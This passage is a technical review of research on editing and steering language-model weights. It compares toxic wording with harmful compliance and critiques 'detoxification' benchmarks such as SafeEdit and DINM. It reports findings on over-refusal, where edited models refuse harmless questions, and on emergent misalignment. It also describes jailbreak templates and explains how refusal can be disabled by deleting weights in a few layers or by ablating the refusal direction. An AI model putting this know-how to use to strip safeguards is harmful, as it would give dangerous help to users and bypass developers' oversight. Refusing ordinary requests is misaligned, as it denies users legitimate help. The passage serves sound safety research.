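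The two lines of research also used different kinds of model. Orgad and colleagues could separate harmful answers from ordinary abilities mainly in models that had been through safety training. They followed OLMo 3 7B through successive stages of training and repeated the hardest test at each of the later stages. After instruction tuning, the best edit that lowered the TriviaQA score by no more than 10 points reduced harmfulness by 38.5%. The reduction was 94.1% after DPO and 95.6% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. It was only 39.7% in Mistral 7B Instruct, which follows instructions but had no explicit safety training. It isn't certain that DPO caused the increase, since Orgad and colleagues did not control the training.

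Separation also depended on model size. In Qwen2.5, Orgad and colleagues found none at 1.5 billion parameters and a clean separation only at 14 billion and above. The offensive value vectors came from GPT-2 medium, a base model smaller than any of these. Orgad and colleagues' method does not work in such models, so the two sets of weights are hard to compare directly. Both could exist in one chat model, since Lee and colleagues showed that DPO leaves the offensive neurons in place.

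Another experiment by Orgad and colleagues gives some reason to expect that separate weights produce harm nobody requested. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad advice, such as bad medical advice, causes it to give harmful answers to unrelated, innocent questions. Deleting the harmful-answer weights before the fine-tuning reduced this effect only occasionally, while deleting weights identified from the bad advice itself was much more effective. An insult in reply to a harmless opening is also unrequested harm, but the analogy is loose and a model might handle the two cases differently.

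### Writing harm, refusing it and recognising it

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether the weights that generate harmful answers are the same ones that produce refusals. Neurologists call it a double dissociation when damage to one brain region impairs ability A but spares B, and damage to another region impairs B but spares A. This is better evidence of separate mechanisms than a single dissociation, because it rules out the possibility that B is just harder to damage. The table shows the corresponding result for two models.

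| Weights deleted | Llama 3.1 8B: refusal rate | Llama 3.1 8B: harmfulness | Qwen2.5 14B: refusal rate | Qwen2.5 14B: harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 0.55 | 100% | 0.17 |
| Weights that support harmful answers | 99% | 0.04 | 100% | 0.00 |
| Weights that support refusal | 6% | 0.73 | 4% | 0.78 |

The researchers supplied the opening of a compliant answer for the harmfulness scores in the first two rows, because the model would otherwise have mostly refused. This was unnecessary for the last row.

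Refusal and the writing of harmful answers are also laid out differently in the network. Deleting the refusal weights in just five to seven consecutive layers had the same effect as deleting them in every layer. A similar search for the weights behind harmful answers found no such block in either Qwen model, and in Llama the block had to include half of the layers. An editor can therefore disable refusal in a few layers, but has to work across much of the network to disable the writing of harmful answers.

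After the harmful-answer weights were deleted, the models could still recognise and explain harm, though less well. Orgad and colleagues again had to supply the start of the reply, because the edited models refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful. With that help, Llama's explanations averaged 4.2 out of 5, down from 4.6 before the edit, and Qwen2.5 14B's averaged 3.9, down from 5.0. Llama still labelled virtually all harmful requests as harmful, but it also labelled 32% of harmless ones that way, up from 2%.

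The knowledge behind the harmful answers also survived the edit. Fine-tuning an edited model on only 30 harmful examples largely restored its harmfulness score. The recovery was incomplete, since some of the new answers had numbered steps and the right vocabulary but no usable information.

Harmful compliance therefore involves at least three things that researchers can separate: recognising that a request is harmful, refusing or not refusing it, and writing the answer. Toxic language might share only one of them.

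### Where the two behaviours probably do meet

Refusal is the most likely common part. Developers train chat models to decline requests for hate speech and requests for weapons in the same way, so one control may well cover both. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Model Surgery*, tested an edit of this kind on Llama 2 Chat. They trained a probe on 500 replies to jailbreak prompts, some of them refusals and some harmful answers, and used it to alter about 5% of the vectors that determine when neurons activate. These are the refusal rates before and after the edit, in percent:

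| Type of request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 72.3 | 84.2 |
| Misinformation | 39.6 | 54.9 |
| Security threats | 73.9 | 85.9 |
| Substance abuse | 76.8 | 87.3 |
| Unlawful activities | 60.4 | 74.5 |

All five rates rose by 10 to 15 points, so the edit affected hate speech about as much as the other forbidden content. Again, the model was asked to produce the hate speech.

*Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering* (2024) reports a similar result for social bias. Steering the model towards biased answers made it refuse, and every direction for bias had a negative cosine similarity with the direction for refusal. This fits a model that has learned to treat biased answers and refusals as alternatives. This explanation doesn't help much with the toxicity tests, which give the model nothing to refuse.

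Another possibility is that toxic language and harmful compliance share a representation of harm. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 probes on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, each for one kind of harmful request, such as racial hate, weapons or employment scams. They used a singular value decomposition of the 55 probe vectors to count the directions needed to capture 95% of the vectors' total squared length. One direction was enough in every layer except the second to last.

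This result probably exaggerates how much the harms have in common. Each probe was trained on only 10 harmful requests, with 10 Alpaca instructions as the harmless comparison. If those instructions were unusual, all 55 probes could have picked up the same irrelevant difference. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which learned directions for harm partly encode demographic or stylistic features of the training data. Deleting the common direction raised the share of safe replies to 100 harmful requests only from 89% to 91%. Steering the model along the direction had a larger effect, cutting the success rate of one jailbreak from 94% to 50%.

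Shah and colleagues also ran their probes on 300 texts from RealToxicityPrompts, one of the few times researchers have applied a harm signal learned from requests to the standard toxicity data. In the layer they report for racial hate, the ten highest-scoring words included "quantify", "wants", "statement" and "terrorism", and none were slurs. With so few training examples this could be noise, but a probe for racial hate that tracked offensive wording should have found some slurs in that dataset.

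### The experiment that would decide the question

The most direct test would make two separate edits to the same chat model. Researchers would delete the parts that offensive wording depends on and measure whether the model still gives useful answers to dangerous requests. Then, starting again from the original model, they would delete the parts that dangerous answers depend on and measure whether the edited model still continues ordinary sentences with abuse.

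| Edit | If the mechanism is shared | If the mechanisms are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Delete what offensive wording needs | Dangerous answers become less useful | Dangerous answers stay as useful as before |
| Delete what dangerous answers need | Offensive continuations become rarer | Offensive continuations stay as common as before |

It is also possible that offensive wording depends on some of the weights for dangerous answers, while dangerous answers don't need anything specific to offensive wording. An edit that suppresses dangerous answers would then reduce offensive wording too, but an edit aimed at offensive wording would not reduce dangerous answers. A researcher who tested only the first kind of edit would wrongly conclude that the two behaviours share one mechanism.

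Llama 3.1 8B would be a sensible choice because Yang and colleagues have already studied its toxicity-related neurons, and Orgad and colleagues have found the weights for harmful answers in its chat version. Orgad and colleagues' scoring method works with any set of texts, so researchers could replace the harmful answers with offensive continuations and keep everything else the same.

Researchers testing for a shared mechanism would need offensive examples that contain no dangerous information and dangerous examples that are polite. Otherwise, an overlap in the weights could simply reflect an overlap in the data. They would need to report results for hate speech on request separately, since that category belongs to both behaviours. They would also have to compare each edit with random deletions of the same size and check that the output was still coherent, because an edited model that repeats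 one letter would score low on both toxicity and harmfulness, which would look like a shared mechanism.

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Orgad and colleagues ran this experiment, and no published study seems to have run both halves of it on one model. *Model Surgery* used the same method to build the edit for resisting jailbreaks and an edit against toxicity, which cut the toxic share of continuations from 51.4% to 5.2%. But it applied the toxicity edit to the base version of Llama 2 and the jailbreak edit to the chat version, and did not test either edit on the other's task. It did test two edits in sequence on one model, but the second targeted negative sentiment.

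*SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark that measures the side effects of activation steering, comes closest to testing whether jailbreaking a model also makes it more toxic. Steering that targeted refusal affected many other behaviours, but jailbreaking the models did not consistently increase toxicity. If refusal also held back offensive wording, toxicity should have risen in every case. However, Orgad and colleagues found that refusal and the generation of harmful answers depend on different weights. Because the steering acted on refusal, the result leaves open whether the same weights produce both dangerous answers and insults.

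## What do knowledge-editing methods called "detoxification" actually change?

Knowledge editing began as a way to correct facts. If a model names a company's former chief executive, an editor changes a few weights so that it names the current one, which takes much less computation than retraining the model. Since 2024, several groups have used similar techniques to make models safer, often calling this "detoxification". They write about toxic layers and toxic parameters, much as Lee and colleagues wrote about GPT-2's neurons for swear words. But most of their experiments measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

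### A benchmark of requests to refuse

*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did much to establish this use of "detoxification". Its benchmark, SafeEdit, tests for harmful compliance. The standard example is a user asking where to sell stolen art.

SafeEdit covers nine unsafe categories: offensiveness, bias, physical harm, mental harm, illegal activities, ethics, privacy, pornography and political sensitivity. Only offensiveness, which includes threats and insults, closely matches toxic language. Even in that category, the benchmark tests how the model responds to harmful requests. For example, one test question is how to use foul language to intimidate someone, and the model passes by refusing to answer.

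GPT-4 wrote 60 questions for each category, 540 in all. Wang and colleagues combined these with 48 attack prompts, which are jailbreak templates with a gap for the question. One of them promises the model a ten-dollar tip, asks for detailed steps and ends with "Step 1, I will", so a model that continues the text is already complying. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote the unsafe answers, and GPT-4 wrote the safe ones. GPT-4's instructions were to open with an apology, say that it could not help and explain why, so a safe answer in SafeEdit is a refusal.

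Existing moderation tools were too inaccurate for this task, so the researchers trained their own classifier on 1,800 replies that people had labelled safe or unsafe. It was right about 97% of the time on replies it had not seen. They then defined two kinds of score. Let *f*′ be the model after an edit that used question *q* inside attack prompt *a*, and let *C* be the classifier:

defence success = the share of pairs (*q*, *a*) for which *C*(*f*′(*q*, *a*)) = safe

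Defence generalisation is the same share measured on inputs other than the one used in the edit. If the edit used the stolen-art question inside a story about a villain explaining his plan, the four generalisation tests are the stolen-art question alone, the same question with the ten-dollar tip, the villain story with a question about manipulating share prices, and a new question with a new attack prompt.

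### DINM step by step

The same paper introduced an editing method, DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), named after a technique for monitoring nerves during surgery. DINM needs only one request, with a safe and an unsafe answer.

Methods for editing facts usually look for the subject of a sentence, such as the company's name, and edit the place where the model processes it. A jailbreak prompt several sentences long has no clear subject. Wang and colleagues also note that a harmful answer is harmful because of its overall meaning, not because of particular words. DINM therefore compares whole answers. It runs the model on the safe answer and the unsafe one, records the residual stream *h* after each layer, and picks the layer where the two are furthest apart:

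toxic layer = the layer ℓ with the largest ‖*h*ℓ(safe) − *h*ℓ(unsafe)‖

Within that layer, DINM changes only the matrix of value vectors, the same kind of matrix that ProFS edits, and freezes everything else. It takes ten steps of ordinary training to reduce this loss:

*L* = 0.1 × (−log *P*(safe answer | request)) + KL(edited ‖ original)

The first term falls as the refusal becomes more probable. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the edited model's predictions on a harmless request have moved from the original model's, and is included to protect the model's other abilities. DINM also adds a sentence to the end of every user message, telling the model to give the correct answer if the request is reasonable.

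DINM selected the last layer of Mistral 7B for all 1,350 test requests. In Llama 2 7B Chat, it selected layer 29 for 1,147 of them and layers 30 and 32 for the rest. Wang and colleagues suggest that different kinds of harm trigger toxicity in the same region. A simpler explanation is that DINM always compares a refusal with a compliant answer, so it finds the layer where those differ most, whatever the subject. The residual stream also tends to grow as each layer adds to it, which would make the two answers look further apart in late layers anyway.

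### What the 96% figure measures

These are the main results, in percent. The last two rows show general ability, measured by accuracy on TriviaQA and word overlap with reference summaries of news articles.

| Test | Llama 2 7B Chat: before | After DINM | Mistral 7B: before | After DINM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same request as in the edit (defence success) | 44.4 | 96.0 | 41.3 | 95.4 |
| Question without the attack prompt | 84.3 | 95.6 | 50.0 | 99.2 |
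| Same question, new attack prompt | 22.0 | 77.3 | 47.2 | 95.0 |
| New question, same attack prompt | 46.6 | 96.6 | 43.3 | 99.6 |
| New question, new attack prompt | 21.2 | 77.5 | 48.7 | 93.6 |
| TriviaQA | 55.2 | 53.4 | 51.2 | 47.5 |
| Summarisation | 22.3 | 20.2 | 16.4 | 13.0 |

For each test request, editing started afresh from the original model, so the 96.0% for Llama is how often the model refuses the request that the edit had just trained it to refuse. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer did slightly better, at 97.7%. The fifth row is more informative because it combines a new question with a new attack prompt. There, DINM reached 77.5% and ordinary fine-tuning only 38.8%, so DINM's advantage is in generalising.

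The sentence added to each message accounts for some of the gain. Averaged over the first five rows, the original Llama scored 43.7%. Adding the sentence alone raised this to 64.8%, the edit alone raised it to 81.7%, and both together raised it to 88.6%. When the researchers edited a randomly chosen layer instead of the "toxic" one, Llama still averaged 80.3%, but Mistral's average fell from 96.6% to 67.9%, slightly worse than adding the sentence without any edit. The choice of layer therefore seems to matter a lot in Mistral and not much in Llama. The choice of example matters too, since three edits of Llama with different examples averaged 84.3%, 87.5% and 92.8% on a separate test set.

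Wang and colleagues measured the loss of general ability after a single edit, on the stolen-art request, and call it relatively minor. But Mistral's TriviaQA score fell by nearly four points, partly because the model began refusing ordinary questions. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, the edited model tended to apologise and say it had no opinions.

Editing the model on one category also made it refuse requests from the others. After an edit on an offensiveness example, Llama gave safe replies to 76.3% of the illegal-activity requests it had previously answered unsafely. The offensiveness examples are also requests, so this shows that refusal carries over between kinds of request, not that removing offensive language also stops a model from helping with crimes.

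### Two meanings of "toxic region"

To explain why DINM works, Wang and colleagues took the probe analysis that Lee and colleagues had used on GPT-2 and repeated it on Mistral, again with abusive comments from a Jigsaw dataset. DPO and supervised fine-tuning barely changed how closely the value vectors in the toxic layer matched the probe, but they shifted the activations feeding into those vectors, much as DPO had in GPT-2. DINM reduced the match by 2.72% and did not shift the activations. Wang and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the toxic region while DINM begins to erase it.

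Their evidence for this is weak. DINM could not have shifted the activations, because it changes only the matrix that comes after them. Also, the probe measures similarity to abusive comments, while the edit trained the model to refuse requests such as the one about stolen art. A 2.72% change in that similarity is unlikely to explain a rise in defence success from 41% to 95%.

The two groups also use the term "toxic regions" differently. For Lee and colleagues, these are the parts of the network that promote offensive words. For Wang and colleagues, a toxic region is a whole matrix in the layer that best separates refusals from compliant answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their term "is different from that in the research by Lee et al." and describe their account of the mechanism as hypothetical. They did not test whether the edited models write fewer insults when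 nobody asks for them.

### Edits that also reject harmless requests

SafeEdit's tests of general ability use trivia questions and news summaries. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argued in *Adaptive Detoxification* that these tests could miss the most likely side effect, which is that the model refuses ordinary instructions. They added a measure called defence locality, which scores how similar in meaning the edited model's answers to harmless instructions are to the original model's. A score near 100 means the answers hardly changed.

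They tested DINM and their own method, ToxEdit, on three chat models. Generalisation here is the average of SafeEdit's four generalisation tests.

| Model | DINM: generalisation | DINM: locality | ToxEdit: generalisation | ToxEdit: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 99.4 | 3.9 | 98.6 | 95.4 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 86.7 | 13.6 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 74.0 | 66.2 | 98.0 | 94.6 |

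DINM's best safety score came with its worst locality score. When a user asked what to feed a sick girlfriend, the edited Llama 3 answered with a string of broken apologies. Its TriviaQA accuracy fell only from 64.8% to 63.0%, so SafeEdit's original tests would have missed nearly all of this damage. Lu and colleagues also saw models edited with other methods repeat text endlessly in reply to harmful requests, and noted that the evaluation still counted such text as safe.

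ToxEdit keeps the original weights and adds an edited copy of one value matrix. A small classifier uses the residual stream at the last prompt token in a middle layer to predict whether the request is harmful. If the request is classified as harmful, the rest of the computation uses the edited copy instead of the original. The researchers trained the classifier on 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, and tuned the edited copy for ten steps to produce a refusal.

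When Lu and colleagues removed the classifier and used the edited matrix for every request, generalisation rose slightly to 99.3, but locality fell from 95.4 to 6.7. The edited weights therefore refuse nearly everything, and the method relies almost entirely on the classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. This design is sensible for preventing harmful compliance, but it would do little about toxic language, because if a model insulted someone who had asked a harmless question, the request would pass through the original weights. When they trained the classifier on prompts from other sources, the model still refused nearly all harmful requests, but locality fell to about 65.

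### Precision Knowledge Editing

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Precision Knowledge Editing*, set out to find "toxic parameter regions" more precisely than DINM does. Their method (PKE) first selects the layer whose weights most affect the output, as measured by the size of the gradient. Within that layer, it selects the neuron whose activation changed most, adjusts its weights, tests the model again, and repeats. The loss combines a toxicity score *T* and a correctness score *C* for the model's output *ŷ*:

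*L* = α*T*(*ŷ*) + β*C*(*ŷ*)

The description does not define how to calculate either score, and minimising this loss as written would lower correctness as well as toxicity. The method selects neurons by comparing activations before and after editing, but the description does not explain how to choose the neurons for the first edit.

Li and colleagues tested the models with jailbreak prompts on subjects such as software vulnerabilities, child safety and data poisoning, and GPT-4o judged whether each attack had succeeded. PKE cut the attack success rate from 67% to 2% in Llama 2 7B and from 73.6% to 4.3% in Mistral 7B Instruct. DINM did almost as well, with 3% and 5%. PKE's clearest reported advantage is in Llama 3 8B, but the numbers conflict. In the text, PKE cuts the rate from 97.6% to 8.5%, compared with 87.6% for DINM. In the results table, PKE cuts it from 11.4% to 4.5%, compared with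 11.1% for DINM. PKE does better in both versions, but the original model is almost defenceless in the first and already fairly safe in the second. None of the tests measured offensive wording separately.

### "Aggression neurons" from questions about technology

The most recent example, *SEDATE* (Basu, Das and colleagues, October 2026), uses a different word for its target, "aggressive" text. It tests whether a model uses the same neurons for such text in every language, which required a corpus of aggressive text and a corpus of harmless text.

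Their aggressive corpus came from TechHazardQA, a dataset of about 7,745 questions. *How (un)ethical are instruction-centric responses of LLMs?* (2024) introduced it to test whether models are easier to misuse when they answer in pseudocode. The dataset's topics include nuclear technology, chemical weapons, cyber security and finance (*Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*, 2026). One question asks how to write a program that secretly records what someone types, including their login codes. Few people would call its wording aggressive. The harmless corpus came from another language model with strong safeguards.

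For each neuron, Basu and colleagues calculated how often it activates per text in each corpus. They then scaled the two rates to add up to 1, giving *p* for the aggressive corpus and 1 − *p* for the harmless one, and calculated the entropy:

entropy = −(*p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*))

A neuron that activates equally often in both corpora has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69, and one that activates in only one corpus has an entropy of 0. A neuron that activates three times as often on the aggressive texts has *p* = 0.75 and an entropy of about 0.56. The researchers kept the neurons that had the lowest entropy and activated more often on the aggressive texts. They repeated this in seven languages and called the neurons common to all seven the core set.

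SEDATE uses the core set to steer activations while the model writes, rather than editing the model's weights. At each token, it averages the activations of these neurons. If the result is above a threshold that harmless text exceeds only 1% of the time, it weakens the neurons and steers the residual stream towards the average for harmless text. If the neurons' average activation stays high for too many tokens in a row, it discards the reply and prints a fixed refusal.

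SEDATE reduced harmful answers. The share of English replies to the TechHazardQA questions that Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe fell by 56.1 percentage points in the base version of Mistral 7B and by 40.1 points in its instruction-tuned version, but by only 1.1 points in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In a small human evaluation of 70 pairs of replies, people judged SEDATE's reply at least as safe as the reply from a model with a safety prompt 76% of the time, and at least as coherent 66% of the time. The method also worked on four sets of harmful questions that the researchers had not used to find the neurons.

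SEDATE hardly changed most models' results on mathematics or reading comprehension, but it made several of them worse at summarising news. For example, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's summarisation score fell from 24.7 to 20.3. Basu and colleagues attribute this to articles about violence or crime, which can activate the neurons even when the task is harmless. This suggests that the neurons respond mostly to dangerous subject matter. They might also respond to insults, but the experiments don't show this, because the selection data contained questions about hazards and the judges rated harm.

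### Broken text that scores as safe

The edited models in SafeEdit's own examples often repeat themselves. After a DINM edit, Mistral answered the stolen-art request by stating three times, in identical words, that selling such items is against the law, and the researchers marked this as a success. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, February 2026) examines how much of the apparent success comes from text like this.

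They use the term pseudo-detoxification for cases where a judge consistently rates an edited model's output as safe, but only because the model has stopped producing meaningful text. In their example, a user asks for a plan to hack a cash machine. A good reply would refuse and explain why, but a damaged model might reply "Car. Car. Car. Car." The judge is right that this reply is harmless, but it isn't evidence that the edit taught the model to refuse or that the model is still usable.

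The researchers added a detector for extreme repetition, which flags replies that consist mostly of one token, repeat the same phrases throughout, or end in a loop. They then edited six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with DINM and tested each on 50 SafeEdit requests. Nearly all the unsafe replies disappeared, but the output of Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 7B consisted almost entirely of repetition. Only Qwen2 7B avoided noticeable damage.

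In that experiment, Dong and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and theirs was 50 times the one Wang and colleagues had used for Mistral. This might look unfair to DINM, but Dong and colleagues also tried five learning rates and between 1 and 15 editing steps. In Mistral, high rates eliminated nearly all unsafe replies but made the text highly repetitive. Low rates caused less repetition but left a moderate number of unsafe replies, even after more editing steps. The other models mostly showed the same trade-off, as did FT-M, an editing method that fine-tunes part of the model directly. Dong and colleagues recommend counting both unsafe and repetitive replies as failures, and they used this count to choose the best settings for each model before running further tests.

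Most earlier tests had reset the model after each edit, but a developer would want one model that resists many kinds of unsafe request. Dong and colleagues therefore applied ten edits in a row, each for a different request, and tested the model on all ten after every edit. If the edits were compatible, the number of failures should have fallen steadily.

| Model | What happened as edits accumulated |
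|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Failures fell steadily |
| Qwen2 7B | Failures fell at first, but results worsened after more than eight edits |
| Ministral 8B | Edits interfered with one another, and unsafe replies increased |
| Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 8B | Repetition increased sharply |

The test used only ten requests in a single random order, and another order might have given different results. But a method that fails after a handful of edits in one random order is not ready for a developer who needs hundreds.

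The last set of tests covered nine languages, using 100 requests that Gemini 2.0 Flash had translated from English. DINM worked consistently across languages only in Qwen2 7B. In the other models its effect was much weaker, particularly in Bengali and Hindi, and some edits made models less safe. In most models, an English edit gave little protection against the same requests in another language.

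Results for Qwen2 depended heavily on the method. DINM reduced unsafe replies from 84 to 7 out of 100 in English and from 86 to 5 in Chinese. An English DINM edit left only 3 unsafe replies in Chinese. FT-M left 31 in English, and when the researchers edited and tested in Chinese it left 82, barely below the original 86. Two human annotators agreed with the automatic judge on at least 95% of these replies. This check covered only Qwen2, the model with the least repetition, so it is less reassuring about the judge's accuracy on the damaged models.

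### Labels and targets

Even Dong and colleagues, who are careful about what the scores mean, write of reductions in "toxicity scores". The usage has also spread to research on offensive wording. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, tested whether DExperts stops GPT-2 from continuing sentences offensively. Their review of toxicity mitigation includes DINM and SafeEdit without saying that these address a different behaviour. *DSCD* (2025), which changes how a model chooses its words but leaves its weights unchanged, also reports "detoxification" results on SafeEdit's harmful questions.

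Other researchers use more accurate labels. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "detoxification" in its original sense and tests its method on ToxiGen and two other collections of hateful or offensive text. Like DINM, *DELMAN* (2025) and *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (2024) edit weights so that models resist harmful requests, but they call this defence against jailbreaks. The table compares each method's label, data and metric, and includes ProFS as an example where all three match.

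| Method | What the paper calls its target | What the data contain | What the metric detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProFS | Toxicity | Offensive and ordinary continuations of the same openings | Offensive wording, according to Detoxify |
| DINM | Toxicity, toxic regions | Harmful requests inside jailbreaks, with refusals and compliant answers | Replies that a classifier rates as safe, including some repetitive text |
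| ToxEdit | Toxicity | SafeEdit's harmful requests, plus harmless prompts | Replies that the same classifier rates as safe, and changes in answers to harmless instructions |
| DSCD | Toxicity, toxic layers | SafeEdit's harmful requests | Replies that a judge such as GPT-4o rates as safe |
| PKE | Toxic content, toxic parameters | Attack prompts on subjects such as software vulnerabilities and data poisoning | Attacks that GPT-4o counts as successful |
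| SEDATE | Aggression | Questions about dangerous uses of technology, plus harmless text | Harmful replies, according to models trained to judge harm |

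## Does an edit proven on offensive wording also stop dangerous help?

ProFS cut GPT-2's toxicity score by 44%, and a developer might hope that a similar edit would also make a chatbot less willing to help with crime. The claim that such a result carries over can mean at least three things, and researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

| Kind of transfer | What stays the same | What changes | Example |
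|---|---|---|---|
| Same edit, new test | The edited model | The behaviour under test | Researchers remove swear-word directions from a chat model, then send it HarmBench requests |
| Same recipe, new data | The editing algorithm | The examples it learns from | Researchers run ProFS again, this time on good and bad replies to harmful requests |
| Same behaviour, new category | The edited model, or at least the method | The subject of the harmful request | Researchers build an edit from requests for hate speech, then try it on requests about crime |

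A developer could skip the tests on dangerous requests only if the model edited to stop offensive wording also reliably passed them. If the editing algorithm has to be rerun on new data to stop dangerous help, the developer still has to build a second edit and test it separately.

### One edited model, two tests

No published study seems to have run both RealToxicityPrompts and a harmful-request benchmark on the same weight-edited model, whichever behaviour the edit targeted. *SteeringSafety* measured toxicity after steering models' refusals, but steering doesn't change the weights. *Model Surgery* targeted both toxicity and harmful compliance, but edited a different model for each.

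The toxicity results give some reason to doubt that an edit proven on offensive wording would also stop dangerous help. The edit removed about 90% of the base model's toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts but only about 50% on ToxiGen. Both benchmarks test offensive text, though ToxiGen contains more implicit hate and fewer slurs. An edit that loses nearly half its effect between two kinds of offensive text seems unlikely to do much about polite instructions for breaking into a network.

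Running HarmBench on the edited GPT-2 wouldn't answer the question either. An edit could reduce harmful compliance by making the model refuse more often or by damaging its ability to write a usable answer, but GPT-2 has no trained refusal to strengthen and already can't write a usable answer. A StrongREJECT judge would therefore score it near zero before and after the edit, while refusal-phrase matching would count most of its rambling as compliance both times. Neither result would show how the edit would affect a chat model.

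Larger base models, such as Mistral 7B, can write more useful answers, but they still have little refusal for an edit to strengthen or damage. This matters because the same edit can have opposite effects on refusal in different models. When Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights that support harmful answers, models with safety training refused more often, while models without it refused less often. (They detected refusals by keyword and included cautionary language.)

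The limitation is weaker for some recent base models. Orgad and colleagues found that Qwen's pre-trained models already refuse some requests, perhaps because their training text includes chatbot conversations. A test on those models would be more informative than one on GPT-2, although a chat model is still the obvious choice.

In a chat model, researchers could partly predict the side effects of a toxicity edit before sending a single harmful request. ProFS removes a few directions *v*₁ to *v*ₖ from what a layer can write. If *r̂* is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the share of its squared length that the edit removes is:

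share removed = (*v*₁ · *r̂*)² + … + (*v*ₖ · *r̂*)²

Suppose the edit removes two directions whose cosine similarities with *r̂* are 0.3 and 0.1. The edited layers then lose 0.09 + 0.01, or 10%, of the refusal direction's squared length. A large share would suggest that the toxicity edit might also weaken refusals. A share near zero would be only mildly reassuring, because the edit could still change the inputs to later layers that affect whether the model refuses. Uppaal and colleagues mostly worked with base models, where the question hardly arises.

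### Steering for one trait can weaken refusal

Activation steering experiments suggest that such side effects are common. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards or away from nine traits, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). None of the traits was about refusing requests.

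To build each steering vector, they used multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the trait and the other doesn't. They recorded the residual stream at the answer letter and averaged the difference between the two answers' vectors over all the questions. They then added multiples of this average, from −1.5 to 1.5, while the model processed requests from JailbreakBench. They sent the harmful requests as written and with two simple jailbreaks, one that dictates how the reply must begin and one that forbids the usual refusal phrases.

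Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50. Most shifts were below 15 points without a jailbreak, but some increases exceeded 30 points with one. Steering towards sycophancy generally made the models more willing to help with harmful requests, which is not very surprising. Steering towards coordinating with other AI systems made them less willing, which is harder to explain from the meaning of the trait.

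One trait was a prejudiced attitude towards a minority group. Steering towards it made models refuse more harmful requests, and also more harmless ones. Steering away from it roughly reversed the effect on harmful requests. Steering a model to be less prejudiced could therefore make it more willing to give dangerous help.

Li and colleagues traced much of this pattern to the refusal direction. The more closely a trait's vector aligned with that direction, the more steering towards the trait reduced the success of attacks. Under the jailbreak that dictates the opening, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the models. The smallest model showed this relationship only in the other two settings. Each correlation uses only nine vectors, but the agreement across models makes chance an unlikely explanation.

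Li and colleagues then removed the part of each vector that lies along the refusal direction and steered again. This reduced the average shift in attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. Overlap with the refusal direction therefore predicts the side effect well but only partly causes it. They suggest that refusal may use several directions, and that later layers may rebuild the removed part.

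These traits are attitudes expressed through multiple-choice answers, so the results don't show what an edit against swearing would do. They do show that intervening on a seemingly unrelated behaviour can increase or decrease refusal, which makes it risky to assume that a toxicity edit won't affect refusal.

### ProFS with broader preferences

Uppaal and colleagues also used ProFS to edit Mistral 7B with 500 pairs of better and worse replies from the HH-Golden dataset. GPT-4o mini, a language model used as the judge, picked the edited model's reply over the original's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for a version trained with DPO on the same amount of data.

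This is reasonable evidence that ProFS can capture preferences broader than a dislike of swear words. It doesn't show that the edited model refuses dangerous requests, because a win rate compares two replies:

win rate = the share of requests for which the judge prefers the edited model's reply

Suppose the original model answers all of 100 dangerous requests. One edited model refuses 78 of them and answers the rest as before. Another refuses none but answers 78 more clearly and courteously. If the judge prefers the first model's refusals and the second model's better-written answers to the original responses, both edited models score 78%, but their attack success rates are 22% and 100%.

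The data makes the score even harder to interpret. HH-Golden is a modified version of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, in which paid workers asked a model for ordinary help or tried to provoke it into harmful replies. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) grouped the provocations into ten topics, including racist language, offensive language, theft, violence, drugs and sexual content. Anthropic had not given the workers a definition of harm, and one tried to provoke the model by asking what it would write in alphabet soup. An average over such requests mixes toxic language, harmful compliance and questions that are neither.

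Chehbouni and colleagues also read about 4,200 of the replies that the workers had preferred as less harmful. Only 11.8% properly declined or explained the problem, 44.5% were useless, and 43.7% were harmful but presumably better than the alternative. These figures don't describe HH-Golden, which replaces the preferred replies with ones from GPT-4. But GPT-4's replies probably also differ from the rejected ones in fluency and layout. This is a problem because ProFS finds whatever differs most between the preferred and rejected replies, and the judge may also reward polish. The judge agreed with the dataset's preferences 93.2% of the time, but if the preferred replies are both safer and better written, that agreement doesn't show which quality the judge rewards.

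Running ProFS on pairs of refusals and compliant answers could make a chat model less safe. ProFS removes the same directions regardless of which answer in each pair is labeled as bad, and with these pairs, one of those directions is likely to resemble the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction made chat models largely stop refusing harmful requests. ProFS edits only some layers and uses a different token, so its effect might be smaller, but there is no reason to expect it to add refusals.

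### Subtracting insults and adding refusals

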